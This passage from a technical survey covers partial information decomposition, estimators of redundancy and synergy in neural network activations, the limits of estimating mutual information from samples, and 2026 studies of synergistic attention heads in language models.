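Therefore, among latents of this kind with equal entropy, the one that maximises the sum in the first line has both the smallest mediation error and the smallest total redundancy error. The goals of minimising these two errors conflict only over how much entropy the latent should have.

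Sometimes the mediation error can be reduced without increasing the redundancy error. For the identical sources in the table, changing the latent from a constant to the first bit and then to both bits reduces the mediation error from 2 bits to 1 and then to 0, while the redundancy error stays at zero. In general, a latent can grow without redundancy error until it is the largest variable that each observable determines. Similarly, a latent that explains all the dependence can shrink without mediation error until it is the mediator with the least entropy. Reducing one kind of error increases the other only between these two sizes, which coincide when an exact natural latent exists.

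These identities can be used to measure how well a proposed latent satisfies the conditions, but finding one to propose still requires a search, and there are far too many functions of a network's activations to try them all.

### Measures with negative atoms

The identities hold for every measure that satisfies the two-source equations, even if some atoms are negative. For the exclusive-or latent, the shared-exclusions measure gives negative redundancy, but each source's 0.585 bits of unique information plus the 0.415 bits of synergy still equal the 1 bit of redundancy error.

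The bound on disagreement between measures can fail when atoms can be negative, because a small error can then be the sum of a large positive atom and a large negative one. For example, suppose the latent is X₁, a fair bit, and X₂ is a copy of X₁, except that 1% of the time it is a coin toss instead. The latent is a good candidate, because its only error is a redundancy error of 0.045 bits, and every measure with non-negative atoms gives exactly 0.955 bits of redundancy. The strict measure based on Gács–Körner common information gives 0 bits of redundancy, 1 bit of information unique to X₁ and −0.955 bits of synergy, and the last two add up to the same 0.045 bits of error.

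Shared exclusions has a milder problem with Wyner's latent for the bit flipped 10% of the time. It gives 0.763 bits of redundancy, more than the 0.702 bits that each observable carries, so the unique information is −0.062 bits for both.

Ten of the 19 measures in Liardi and colleagues' comparison guarantee non-negative atoms for two sources. For the other nine, the bound still applies to any system whose four atoms are all non-negative.

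### More than two observables

With three observables, the strong redundancy error for X₁, measured by conditional mutual information, is I(X₂,X₃;Λ|X₁). It is the sum of the 13 atoms, out of 18, that source 1 does not provide alone. The mediation error becomes the conditional total correlation, which is zero only if all the observables are independent given the latent:

TC(X₁,X₂,X₃|Λ) = H(X₁|Λ) + H(X₂|Λ) + H(X₃|Λ) − H(X₁,X₂,X₃|Λ)

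These are still standard quantities, but "strong" and "weak" no longer cover all the ways a latent can be redundant. A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* proposed using Williams and Beer's lattice to describe the rest. In this scheme, a latent is redundant over a collection of groups of observables if each group at least approximately determines it. For three observables, strong redundancy corresponds to {1}{2}{3} and weak redundancy to {12}{13}{23}.

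In the earlier example of a message, a random key and their exclusive-or, the message is redundant over {1}{23}, because one can read it from source 1 or decrypt it from the other two. The full list of all three bits is redundant only over {12}{13}{23}. Both latents are weakly but not strongly redundant, so the finer description is needed to show that only the message can still be recovered when sources 2 and 3 are both lost.

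The commenter suggested preferring latents that many groups determine, with the groups as small as possible. More groups mean more redundancy, and smaller groups mean less reliance on synergy. Together with mediation, these preferences could rank candidate latents, although some would be better in one respect and worse in another. The scheme could also describe a concept such as "dog", which no single atom reveals, as redundant over all the groups of atoms large enough to identify the animal.

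The scheme uses the lattice without a redundancy measure. To place a latent, one calculates H(Λ|A) for each group A and lists the smallest groups for which it is close to zero. Five observables require 31 calculations, compared with 7,579 atoms in a full PID. The scheme is still impractical for a whole layer, since 100 neurons form more than 10³⁰ groups. The result also depends on what counts as close to zero. For example, the number of coin flips needed to "determine" a coin's bias depends on the permitted error.

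Any PID with non-negative atoms agrees with this placement. When every group in a collection determines the latent exactly, all the information about the latent lies in the atoms at or below that collection in the lattice. But the few measures that guarantee non-negative atoms for three or more sources can each count independent sources as redundant.

The proposal did not include a theorem, but the exact case shows which collections preserve the guarantee that a mediator determines every redundant latent. Given the mediator, the observables are independent, so a latent that several groups each determine can vary only with the observables that belong to all of those groups. If no observable belongs to all of them, the latent cannot vary, so the mediator determines it. Eight of the 18 collections for three observables meet this condition, including {1}{23} and {12}{13}{23}. The collection {12}{13}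 does not, because observable 1 is in both groups, so even its private noise would count as redundant.

The commenter also suggested adding each natural latent to the list of variables and repeating the search. Higher-level latents could then be functions of lower-level ones. For example, the general features of trees might be a function of the features of each species. Another suggestion was to consider several agents that see different but overlapping parts of the world. The lattice would show which latents all of them can recover, and the mediation condition would show which parts of the world those latents help them predict.

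## Estimating redundancy from network activations

Every redundancy measure is defined on a known probability distribution, but recording a network's activations gives only a finite set of samples, often with hundreds of dimensions. Estimating a PID from these samples is harder than estimating mutual information, and even mutual information has no useful value in an ordinary network unless one changes the network or the question.

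### Infinite information and the choice of bins

An ordinary trained network is deterministic, so its finely graded activations can identify the input regardless of what the network has learned. The mutual information between the input and the activations is then infinite if the inputs vary continuously, and log₂ 60,000 ≈ 15.9 bits for a dataset of 60,000 images.

A single neuron's activation can identify the image, since two images rarely produce exactly the same real number. Neurons that output exactly 0 for many inputs are a partial exception. An activation that identifies the image also determines its label, which has an entropy of 3.32 bits if the ten digits are equally common. Two such neurons each carry 3.32 bits about the label, and together they still carry 3.32 bits, so every PID without negative atoms classifies all 3.32 bits as redundant, even if the network's weights are random.

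The traditional remedy is to sort the activations into bins and treat each bin as one value, but the result then depends on the choice of bins. If a neuron's activation is spread evenly between 0 and 1, it carries 3.32 bits about the input with ten bins and 9.97 bits with a thousand.

Naftali Tishby's information bottleneck theory describes a good representation as one that keeps information about the label and discards the rest of the input. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby binned the activations of small networks during training. They found that the layers first gained information about the label and later lost information about the input, and they suggested that this compression helps networks generalise. In 2018, Andrew Saxe and colleagues disputed this, arguing that the compression appeared with saturating activation functions such as tanh but generally not with the more common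 ReLU, and that networks could generalise without it.

Saturation can look like compression when activations are binned. Suppose a neuron computes tanh(wx) for an input x spread evenly between −1 and 1, and we sort its activations into ten bins of width 0.2. For w = 1, the binned activation carries 2.98 bits about the input. For w = 100, nearly all activations are close to −1 or 1, and it carries only 1.11 bits. Yet the neuron has lost no information, because each input still produces a different activation. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon invariants*, conclude that such estimates can at most measure how the activations cluster geometrically.

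### Noise and coarse activations

Adding Gaussian noise to the activations makes the mutual information finite, but its value depends on the amount of noise. If a neuron's activation is Gaussian with variance 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, the noisy activation carries ½ log₂(1 + 1/σ²) bits about the original, which is 3.33 bits for σ = 0.1 and 6.64 bits for σ = 0.01. The estimate also depends on the neuron's scale. In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output, but it raises the estimate because the same noise hides less of the larger activation. If the network normally runs without this noise, the estimate describes a noisy version of it.

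The other option is to restrict each neuron's activation to a few levels during both training and use, as Ehrlich and colleagues did. The levels are then the network's real states, so the result doesn't depend on a later choice of bins. Gutknecht and colleagues did the same with eight levels, rounding each activation to a level at random, and also counted over the full training set. The result describes how the network encodes those images rather than images in general.

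Coarse activations help only when the layer is small. Five neurons with eight levels each have 32,768 possible patterns, fewer than the 60,000 training images in the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, so some images must share a pattern. Twenty such neurons have more than 10¹⁸ possible patterns, so every image could easily have its own, which would bring back the original problem.

### What a finite sample can establish

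Even when mutual information is finite and well defined, a sample cannot always show that it is large. McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that no method whose guarantee holds for every distribution can certify more than about ln N nats from N samples. (One nat is 1.44 bits.) *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) includes a version of the proof and notes that the required sample size grows exponentially with the mutual information. Certifying 10 bits takes on the order of a thousand samples, and 30 bits takes on the order of a billion.

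The birthday problem illustrates how sample size limits the amount of shared information a method can certify. Suppose two variables always have the same identification number as each other, and no number repeats across 1,000 samples. If there are 10 million equally likely numbers, the variables share 23.3 bits, and the chance of seeing no repeats is about 95%. If there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ equally likely numbers, they share 1,000 bits, but the samples would also contain no repeats. A method that is rarely wrong in the first case therefore cannot certify much more than 23 bits in the second.

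This limit hardly matters for a target with ten classes, because no source can carry more than 3.32 bits about the label. It matters much more when both variables are whole layers, as in a search for natural latents, since the layers may share hundreds of bits. The limit applies only to guarantees for arbitrary distributions. If the data are known to be Gaussian, a good estimate of their covariances is enough to estimate the mutual information, however large it is.

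The limit also applies to neural estimators. The popular InfoNCE estimator trains a network to pick out a variable's true partner from a batch of K candidates. Its estimate cannot exceed log₂ K bits, which is 10 bits for a batch of 1,024. More generally, Kleinman, Achille and colleagues note in *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (2022) that the number of samples needed to reconstruct a distribution grows exponentially with its dimension.

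Small samples also inflate estimates of mutual information. With N samples, the estimate for two discrete variables with a and b values is too high by about (a − 1)(b − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits. Suppose two eight-level neurons are independent of each other and of a ten-class label. With 5,000 samples, each neuron appears to carry 0.009 bits about the label, but the pair, which has 64 joint values, appears to carry 0.082 bits. The difference, about 0.07 bits, is false synergy under MMI. The error grows with the number of joint values, so larger groups of neurons tend to look more synergistic than they are.

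### Optimisation over discrete distributions

For variables with few values, one can calculate BROJA directly by finding the probability table q(x₁, x₂, t) that minimises the information the sources together carry about the target, while keeping each source's joint distribution with the target fixed. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is global.

The difficulty is the size of the table. Two eight-level neurons and a ten-class label need 8 × 8 × 10 = 640 entries, but two groups of five such neurons with the same label need more than 10 billion. Liang and colleagues introduced two algorithms for this problem in 2023. CVX solves it directly for small discrete sources. BATCH approximates the table with neural networks and normalises their output to preserve the required relationships.

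In *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions*, Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) tested BATCH on synthetic datasets in which they controlled what the sources shared. When the true redundancy was 0.58 and every other part was 0, BATCH estimated the redundancy at 0.29. When all the information was synergistic, 0.56 in total, it estimated the synergy at 0.15 and the redundancy at 0.11, although the true redundancy was 0. These tests come from the developers of a competing method, but they show that a PID estimate can misjudge both the kind and the amount of information.

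### Gaussian sources and targets

If the variables are jointly Gaussian, their covariances determine every mutual information. With Σ for a covariance matrix and det for its determinant,

I(X;T) = ½ log₂ (det Σ_T / det Σ_{T|X})

where Σ_{T|X} is the covariance of the target that remains once X is known.

Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition*, used this to compute BROJA for groups of neurons. The only thing left to optimise is the covariance between the two sources given the target. For two groups of 100 neurons this is a matrix of 10,000 numbers, whereas a table for the same neurons with just two levels each would have at least 2²⁰⁰ entries. The algorithm repeats two steps:

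1. Change the matrix slightly in the direction that most reduces the information the sources carry together.
2. If the result is not a possible covariance matrix, set its negative eigenvalues to zero and rescale it.

Venkatesh and colleagues tested the algorithm on combinations of independent systems with known answers. BROJA equals MMI for a one-dimensional Gaussian target, and it is additive over independent systems, so its values can be calculated for each dimension and summed. For example, suppose the target has two independent dimensions, each with variance 1. Source 1 observes the first dimension multiplied by 3 and the second multiplied by 1, each with independent noise of variance 1. Source 2 has these multipliers reversed. The stronger observation of a dimension carries ½ log₂ 10 = 1.66 bits and the weaker one carries 0.5 bits. BROJA therefore gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 bit of redundancy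 and 1.16 bits of unique information for each source. MMI applied to the whole system gives 2.16 bits of redundancy and no unique information, because both sources carry the same total. MMI can therefore be badly wrong when the target has several dimensions.

Zhao and colleagues proved that a non-Gaussian distribution cannot give a lower minimum. This had been unclear, and if one could, the earlier algorithm would overestimate unique information. For fixed covariances, a Gaussian leaves the most uncertainty about the target, so replacing any candidate with a Gaussian that has the same covariances never increases the information. Their algorithm, Thin-PID, has errors below 10⁻¹² on examples with known answers, compared with more than 10⁻⁸ for the earlier algorithm. In timing tests on sources with up to 1,000 dimensions, Thin-PID was also over ten times faster when both sources had more than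 100 dimensions.

The errors are this small when the covariances are known exactly. With N samples, the estimated mutual information between unrelated Gaussian variables of dimensions a and b is too high by about ab/(2N) nats. For 100 neurons, a ten-dimensional target and 1,000 samples, this is about 0.7 bits. Two such groups of neurons, both unrelated to the target, would each appear to carry this much information about it, and MMI would count roughly that amount as redundant. Venkatesh and colleagues proposed the first bias correction for PID estimates and describe it as heuristic. They also applied their method to recordings from mice and found more redundancy between visual brain areas when a stimulus was relevant to the animal's behaviour.

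### Many Gaussian sources

*Redundancy and Synergy in Multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell Order* (Kolchinsky, 2026) extends Kolchinsky's redundancy measure, which can handle more than two sources, to Gaussian variables. One source is below another in the Blackwell order exactly when it leaves at least as much uncertainty about the target in every direction. Each source corresponds to an ellipsoid that extends furthest in the directions the source reveals best. The redundant information corresponds to the largest ellipsoid that fits inside all of these and contains the sphere representing no information.

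In the two-dimensional example, each source leaves a tenth of the variance unexplained in one dimension and half in the other. The redundant variable must leave at least half unexplained in each dimension, so it carries ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit, the same as under BROJA. Unlike a single number, the ellipsoid also shows which directions of the target the sources share.

The calculation optimises one matrix with the dimensions of the target and remains convex for any number of sources. Kolchinsky tested it with up to 1,000 dimensions or sources. The algorithm calculates upper and lower limits for the exact optimum and stops when they are within 0.014 bits of each other. These limits bound the error from the optimisation, but not the error from estimating the covariances.

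In a Gaussian version of the two-bit copy, each source is a noisy observation of a different, independent half of the target. MMI gives 0.5 bits of redundancy and Kolchinsky's measure gives 0. He found that his is the only non-trivial measure computable for any number of Gaussian sources that both assigns no redundancy in such cases and never increases when a source is added.

Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Closed-Form Gaussian Estimators for Multi-Source Partial Information Decomposition*, avoid optimisation altogether. They extend their intervention measure, which treats the sources as independent once the target is known. For two one-dimensional sources whose correlations with the target are ρ₁ and ρ₂, the redundancy is

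R = ½ log₂ (1/(1 − ρ₁²ρ₂²))

If each source is the target plus independent noise with the same variance as the target, ρ₁² and ρ₂² are both 0.5 and the redundancy is 0.208 bits. MMI and BROJA give 0.5 bits for the same covariances. This difference comes entirely from the definitions, so more data would not reduce it.

In a test with five sources and 1,000 samples, the average estimates were within about 0.003 bits of the true values, and the standard deviation across trials was below 0.045 bits. For 300 sources, calculating the total synergy or a source's unique information took less than a second. However, Lyu and colleagues define redundancy only for two sources, because they believe the lattice for three or more has a structural inconsistency. Splitting the synergy by the number of sources involved took more than 1,000 seconds for 15 sources, and some of the parts can be negative.

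All these methods need targets that are at least roughly Gaussian. Class labels are not, so the methods are better suited to measuring how redundantly several neurons or layers represent another layer's activations. Kolchinsky shows that his Gaussian value is an upper bound on redundancy for some non-Gaussian targets, but only if one can predict the target from each source with Gaussian errors of constant size.

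### Transforming activations into Gaussians

Zhao and colleagues extended Thin-PID to non-Gaussian distributions with normalising flows, which are neural networks that compute invertible functions. An invertible transformation of each variable leaves all mutual informations and BROJA atoms unchanged. The extended method, Flow-PID, trains one flow for each source and one for the target, so that each transformed source is approximately jointly Gaussian with the transformed target. It then applies Thin-PID to the transformed variables.

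Flow-PID was tested on Gaussian data with a two-dimensional target, distorted by invertible functions so that the true values were known. For sources with 100 and 60 dimensions, it estimated the redundancy as 4.34, when the true value was 5.71, and the first source's unique information as 0.36, when the true value was 1.01. Its redundancy estimates were 20% to 25% too low at every size tested, including two-dimensional sources. Applying the Gaussian method directly to the distorted data was much worse, giving a redundancy of 1.48 and assigning unique information to the wrong source. Flow-PID therefore recovers the general pattern better than the exact amounts, at least on data for which a perfect flow exists.

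The true PID of real data is unknown, but one can still check estimates for consistency. A source's redundant and unique information must add up to its mutual information with the target, which cannot depend on the other source in the pair. In UR-FUNNY, a dataset of talks used to predict whether a remark is humorous, Flow-PID's values for the audio add up to 1.17 when paired with the video but only 0.03 when paired with the text. The values from Liang and colleagues' algorithms add up to 0.02 in both cases. Flow-PID also gives totals above 1.2 for every pair, although a binary label has an entropy of at most 1 bit.

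The consistency check is stronger evidence against Flow-PID's values here than the models' accuracies are against the older algorithms' values. Zhao and colleagues point out that the older algorithms often give totals below 0.5, even though models reach over 75% accuracy on many of the datasets. But for two equally common labels, 75% accuracy requires only 0.19 bits.

### Counting neighbours

A different approach estimates probabilities from nearby samples. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 recordings have nearly the same target value as a given recording. Of the same 1,000, 40 are close to it in source 1 or source 2, and 12 of those 40 are also close in the target. Being close in at least one source therefore raises the probability of a similar target value from 10% to 30%, which gives log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of redundancy for this recording under shared exclusions. Averaging over all recordings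 gives the overall redundancy. Ehrlich and colleagues published an estimator of this kind in 2024. It refines the simple count by using each point's nearest neighbours to set the distance that counts as close.

The method assumes no particular distribution and works with more than two sources. But it uses one distance for all the sources, so multiplying one neuron's activations by ten changes which recordings count as close and can change the redundancy. Researchers therefore have to put the sources on a common scale first. The method needs many more samples in high dimensions, where even the nearest recordings may be far away. Pakman and colleagues' estimator for continuous BROJA, which models the dependencies between variables separately from their individual distributions, is also practical only in low dimensions.

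### What a decoder can extract

Instead of trying to estimate all the information in the activations, one can ask how much a particular kind of decoder can use. If V is a family of decoders, such as all linear classifiers or all networks of a certain design, the usable information is

I_V(X;T) = H(T) − min E[log₂ (1/f(T|X))], over all decoders f in V

Here f(t|x) is the probability that the decoder assigns to target value t after reading x, and E is the average over the data. If V contains every possible decoder, this equals mutual information.

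Usable information avoids the problem of deterministic networks, because a smooth decoder cannot identify 60,000 images from the last decimal places of one neuron's activation. Unlike mutual information, it can also increase with processing. Given two independent bits, a linear classifier gets 0 bits about their exclusive-or, whereas a small neural network gets the full bit. If a layer computes the exclusive-or, the linear classifier can read it from that layer's output. Usable information is therefore a better measure of what later layers with limited computing power can extract.

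Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant Information Neural Estimator*, used the idea to measure redundancy. Their method, RINE, trains a separate decoder for each source and requires both decoders to make the same predictions. Neither can then use anything that is available only from its own source. RINE minimises

½ [loss of f₁ + loss of f₂] + β × (average difference between their predictions)

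and subtracts the decoders' average loss from H(T) to get the redundancy. A high β from the start can lead both decoders to ignore their inputs and always make the same guess, so training begins with a low β and increases it gradually.

RINE gave 0.006 bits of redundancy for two sources with only unique information, 0.007 bits for the AND gate, and 0.977 bits for a system with one redundant and one synergistic bit. The correct values are 0, 0 and 1 under the strict definition that RINE generalises, which requires both sources to determine the shared variable exactly.

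In a fourth test, one source was an exact copy of the target and the other was a copy with rare errors. RINE gave 0.984 bits, close to the second copy's mutual information with the target. The strict definition gives 0, but RINE allows some disagreement between the decoders at any finite β. For example, if the second copy of a fair bit is wrong in 0.1% of cases and the losses are in nats, the best decoders ignore their inputs only when β exceeds about 500. The test used β = 15. With β = 50, which Kleinman and colleagues used in most of their experiments, errors in about 1% of cases would be enough to reduce the redundancy to 0. The value of β should be reported with the result because it determines how much noise RINE tolerates.

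Kolchinsky (2024), in *Partial Information Decomposition*, makes this kind of tolerance part of the definition. One picks a source at random and uses its reading to produce a new variable. Given the target, this variable may reveal at most r bits about which source was picked. Kolchinsky's redundancy is the most the variable can reveal about the target when r = 0. As r increases, this maximum rises towards the sources' average mutual information with the target, going from 0 to 1 bit for the two-bit copy. The whole curve is more informative than one number because it can distinguish sources that share almost everything from sources that share nothing.

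Kleinman and colleagues also applied RINE to pairs of partial views of small photographs from CIFAR-10, using image-recognition networks as decoders. Redundancy about the object in the image increased as the left and right crops overlapped more. Pairs of colour channels were more redundant than pairs of crops, and the pair of coarse and fine detail was the least redundant. These results are plausible, but there are no true values to compare them with. In a synthetic test, adding irrelevant noisy units to the sources left the redundancy almost unchanged but lowered the cosine similarity between them. This is useful for comparing layers, because most of a layer's activity may be unrelated to the chosen target.

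A decoder that trains badly can underestimate redundancy, and one that memorises the training data can overestimate it. RINE also measures only the amount of redundancy, not which features the two sources share.

### Extracting the common variable

The Gács–Körner variational autoencoder (Kleinman et al., 2022) does not need a target. It takes two views of the same thing, such as two images, and learns three sets of latent variables, one for what the views have in common and one for what is private to each view. It is trained to reconstruct both views from these variables. A penalty keeps the common latents inferred from one view close to those inferred from the other. A second penalty discourages the model from using the private latents, so that shared information goes into the common ones.

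The main test used computer-generated images of coloured objects. The two views had the same object shape, size and viewing angle, which together amount to 8.91 bits. The colours of the floor, wall and object varied independently. A decoder recovered 8.54 bits about the shared properties from the common latents and practically nothing about the colours. The private latents contained almost all the information about the colours, plus 0.75 bits about the shared properties.

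In this dataset, the shared properties are an exact natural latent, since each image reveals them and the images are independent given those properties. The test therefore shows that a neural network can find an 8.91-bit natural latent from images alone. It does not cover views that share properties only approximately. For such views, the exact Gács–Körner common information can fall to 0, and the strength of the penalty determines what counts as common, as it does with RINE.

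The amount of common information is harder to measure than its content. The autoencoder's estimate of the information in its common latents was 15.0 bits, far above the true 8.91. Kleinman and colleagues explain that this estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the common information in the data. Their theorem guarantees only that an ideal version of the method separates common from private information, not that each shared concept, such as shape or size, gets its own latent.

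| Method | Quantity | Main assumption | Largest reported test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATCH | BROJA, two sources | Neural networks can represent the joint distribution | Synthetic high-dimensional features | Redundancy of 0.29 instead of 0.58 |
| Thin-PID | BROJA, two sources | Gaussian | 1,000 and 100 dimensions | Within 10⁻¹² for known covariances |
| Flow-PID | BROJA, two sources | An invertible function makes the data Gaussian | 100 and 60 dimensions | Redundancy 20–25% too low |
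| Closed-form Gaussian | Intervention measure | Gaussian | 500 sources for speed, five for accuracy | Average within 0.003 bits with 1,000 samples |
| Gaussian Blackwell | Kolchinsky's redundancy, any number of sources | Gaussian | 1,000 dimensions or sources | Within 0.014 bits for known covariances |
| RINE | Redundancy for a family of decoders | Suitable decoders and β | Images of 32 × 32 pixels | Within 0.023 bits on four small systems |
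| Gács–Körner autoencoder | Common information, no target | Suitable networks and penalties | Pairs of rendered images | 8.54 of 8.91 bits recovered |

*RINE's accuracy is relative to the strict definition for three systems and to a noise-tolerant one for the imperfect copy.*

### Summaries that avoid the lattice

When a full decomposition has too many atoms, one can calculate a few totals from entropies alone. The best known is O-information, which Rosas and colleagues introduced in 2019. For n variables it is

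Ω = (n − 2) H(X₁, …, Xₙ) + Σ [H(Xᵢ) − H(all variables except Xᵢ)]

O-information requires only 2n + 1 entropies for n variables and doesn't single out a target. It is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does. For three variables it equals co-information, so redundancy and synergy can cancel in the same way.

Gutknecht and colleagues propose two other totals, which do use a target. They call them Shannon invariants because they have the same value under every PID that satisfies the standard equations. The average degree of redundancy is

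r = Σ I(Xᵢ;T) / I(X₁, …, Xₙ;T)

An atom that is available from three single sources contributes to three of the mutual informations in the sum. So r is the average number of single sources from which one can get a bit of the information. The average degree of vulnerability is

v = Σ I(Xᵢ;T | all other sources) / I(X₁, …, Xₙ;T)

This is the average number of sources that are indispensable for a bit, meaning that losing any one of them would make it unavailable.

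| System | r | v | O-information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied bit | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| XOR | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Copied bit and XOR combined | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two different halves, with an irrelevant shared bit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| XOR-source-copy (three sources) | 1.5 | 0 | +1 |

*O-information is in bits and includes the target as one of the variables.*

The last row, the XOR-source-copy, shows an advantage of these totals. Any two of its neurons are independent, and no PID can satisfy all the usual requirements, but v = 0 still shows that any single neuron can be lost without losing information. In the third and fourth rows, one system contains a redundant bit and the other does not, but all their entropies are equal, so no total of this kind can distinguish them. If no atom is negative, r > 1 proves that some information is available from more than one source, but r ≤ 1 does not rule this out.

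O-information also depends on which variables one includes. For the XOR-source-copy, it is +1 bit with the target included but −1 bit for the three neurons alone.

Liardi, Blackburne and colleagues (2025) object in *A scalable estimator of higher-order information in complex dynamical systems* that O-information gives only the balance between redundancy and synergy. Their alternative holds fixed the relationship between each single source and each component of the target, then finds the least information the sources could jointly carry about the target. Any information the real system carries beyond this minimum is higher-order. For Gaussian variables the calculation is a convex optimisation, and in three small test systems it correctly assigned higher-order information only to the one modelled on XOR. But the remaining, lower-order part combines redundant and unique information, so the method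 isolates something like synergy but not redundancy.

Large layers cause a further problem for the Shannon invariants. If the target is the identity of one of 10,000 training images, it has only 13.3 bits of entropy, while 127 neurons with eight levels can hold up to 381 bits. Those neurons will probably distinguish all the images without a 128th, so v will be close to 0 for almost any network of that size. The totals also don't show which neurons share information or what that information is about. They can show that a layer is redundant overall, but finding concepts requires knowing where in the layer to look.

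## Redundancy and synergy measured inside single networks

In 2026, several groups measured how the parts of a trained network share information. The most prominent result is that attention heads in the middle layers of language models interact synergistically, while heads in the early and late layers interact redundantly. Researchers have found versions of this pattern in several models, but it is less certain that it reflects synergy.

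### The synergistic core

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues adapted a method that Andrea Luppi and colleagues used to study the human brain in 2022. Luppi's group found mostly redundant interactions in regions that handle sensation and movement, and mostly synergistic ones in regions linked to complex thought.

The new study treated individual attention heads as the sources in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. In a fourth model, DeepSeek V2 Lite, the sources were experts, blocks that the model selects from for each token. The models answered 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories that ranged from correcting grammar to writing a dialogue about comforting a friend. A head's output at each token is a vector, and the researchers recorded only its length (the L2 norm). Each prompt gave a series of 100 numbers per head.

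For every pair of heads, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues calculated how much redundant and synergistic information the current lengths provide about the next ones. They averaged the results over prompts and over each head's partners, ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other. In all the models, the resulting score was highest in the middle layers and lowest towards both ends.

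This pattern comes from training, so the transformer architecture alone cannot explain it. In early snapshots of the model Pythia-1B, the scores look random across layers, and the peak in the middle emerges gradually.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, repeated the core of the design with five models and ten questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Their results were less uniform. Synergistic heads were concentrated in the middle of Qwen3-8B but somewhat earlier in Qwen3-4B. In Llama 3.1, layers with more synergistic heads alternated with layers with more redundant ones, and the pattern in Gemma 3 was broad and noisy. The only pattern common to the models was that the highest scores lay away from the outermost layers.

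The score is also only relative, because a difference of ranks orders the heads within one model but does not show whether any head has more synergy than redundancy in bits.

### What persistent synergy measures

Both studies use integrated information decomposition (ΦID), which Pedro Mediano and colleagues developed to extend PID to several targets. The sources are the current states of two heads and the targets are their next states. At each step, information can be redundant, unique to the first head, unique to the second, or synergistic. Each atom pairs one of these four forms now with one at the next step, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 atoms. For example, information goes from unique to redundant if only one head carries it now but both will carry it at the next step.

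Only nine mutual informations relate the two heads' present to their future, which is too few to determine 16 atoms. Liardi, Blackburne and Mediano (2026) note in *An information-geometric formulation of distributed computation* that the choice among competing measures therefore rests on practical or axiomatic grounds. With MMI, the redundant-to-redundant atom is the smallest of the four mutual informations between one head now and one head at the next step. Both language-model studies use this atom to measure redundancy and the synergistic-to-synergistic atom to measure synergy.

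Zhang and colleagues used MMI. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues give the formula for I_min in their methods, but Riedl and Rosas, one of whom also worked on that study, say the study used MMI. Both measures are a problem here because they assign a full bit of redundancy to the two-bit copy, even though its sources are independent.

Suppose two heads have no influence on each other, and each is an independent fair bit that never changes. Each head predicts its own next state perfectly and reveals nothing about the other. One would expect 1 bit to stay unique to each head. MMI instead gives the following atoms:

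| Now ↓ / Next → | Redundant | Unique to head 1 | Unique to head 2 | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unique to head 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unique to head 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Synergistic | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

*All values in bits.*

The atoms add up to the correct total of 2 bits. But the measured synergy is 2 bits and the measured redundancy is 0, so two unconnected heads look entirely synergistic.

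The same thing happens with continuous values. Take two Gaussian series that do not influence each other but receive correlated random disturbances. Let c be the correlation between the series, and φ the correlation of each with its own next value. A head provides a = ½ log₂ (1/(1 − φ²)) bits about its own next value and b = ½ log₂ (1/(1 − φ²c²)) bits about the other's. If the series are not identical, MMI gives

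persistent redundancy = b
persistent synergy = 2a − b

For φ = 0.8, uncorrelated heads have 1.474 bits of synergy and no redundancy, while heads with a correlation of 0.9 have 0.947 bits of synergy and 0.527 bits of redundancy. A ranking based on these numbers would separate heads that fluctuate independently from heads that fluctuate together, even though no head affects another. The co-information avoids this problem because it is zero for any such correlation. Each head carries *a* bits about the pair's next state, and the two together carry 2*a*.

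The middle layers may therefore contain heads whose output lengths vary more independently, which is a simpler claim than synergy. Comparing the scores with those of artificial series that are equally persistent but do not interact could test this. Riedl and Rosas say that pairwise rankings of this kind need such a baseline, but Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues do not report one.

Another check would be to use a different measure, which neither study reports doing. For two sources and a target, Liardi, Blackburne and Mediano construct two simplified distributions, each with only one source providing information about the target directly. They define synergy as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real distribution and the closest blend of the two. For the two-bit copy, a blend reproduces the real distribution exactly, so the synergy is 0. If the middle layers still scored highest under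 this measure, the case for a synergistic core would be much stronger.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also acknowledge that using output lengths is a limitation. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) both have length 5 but point in perpendicular directions. If two heads both produce larger outputs at the start of a sentence, their lengths will look redundant even if one carries information about grammar and the other about the topic. The targets are also lengths, so the analysis cannot identify a concept that the heads share.

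Pairwise analysis can also miss larger groups. If a head's next state is the exclusive-or of three independent heads, no two of those three provide any information about it.

### What ablation and fine-tuning add

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also tested whether synergistic heads matter for the model's behaviour. They switched off heads one after another, starting with the highest scores. This changed the model's next-token predictions more than switching off heads in random order. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, accuracy fell most when they added noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads, less when they added it to random heads, and least when they added it to the most redundant heads.

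This shows that the score identifies important heads, but not why they are important. The high-scoring heads are mostly in the middle layers, while random heads are spread over the whole network, so the test may only show that the middle layers matter more. Comparing high- and low-scoring heads from the same layer would separate the effect of the score from the effect of the layer, but the study doesn't do this. Zhang and colleagues excluded the first and last layers from their ablation test and found the same order of effects in Gemma 3. This rules out those two layers as the cause, but not differences among the remaining layers.

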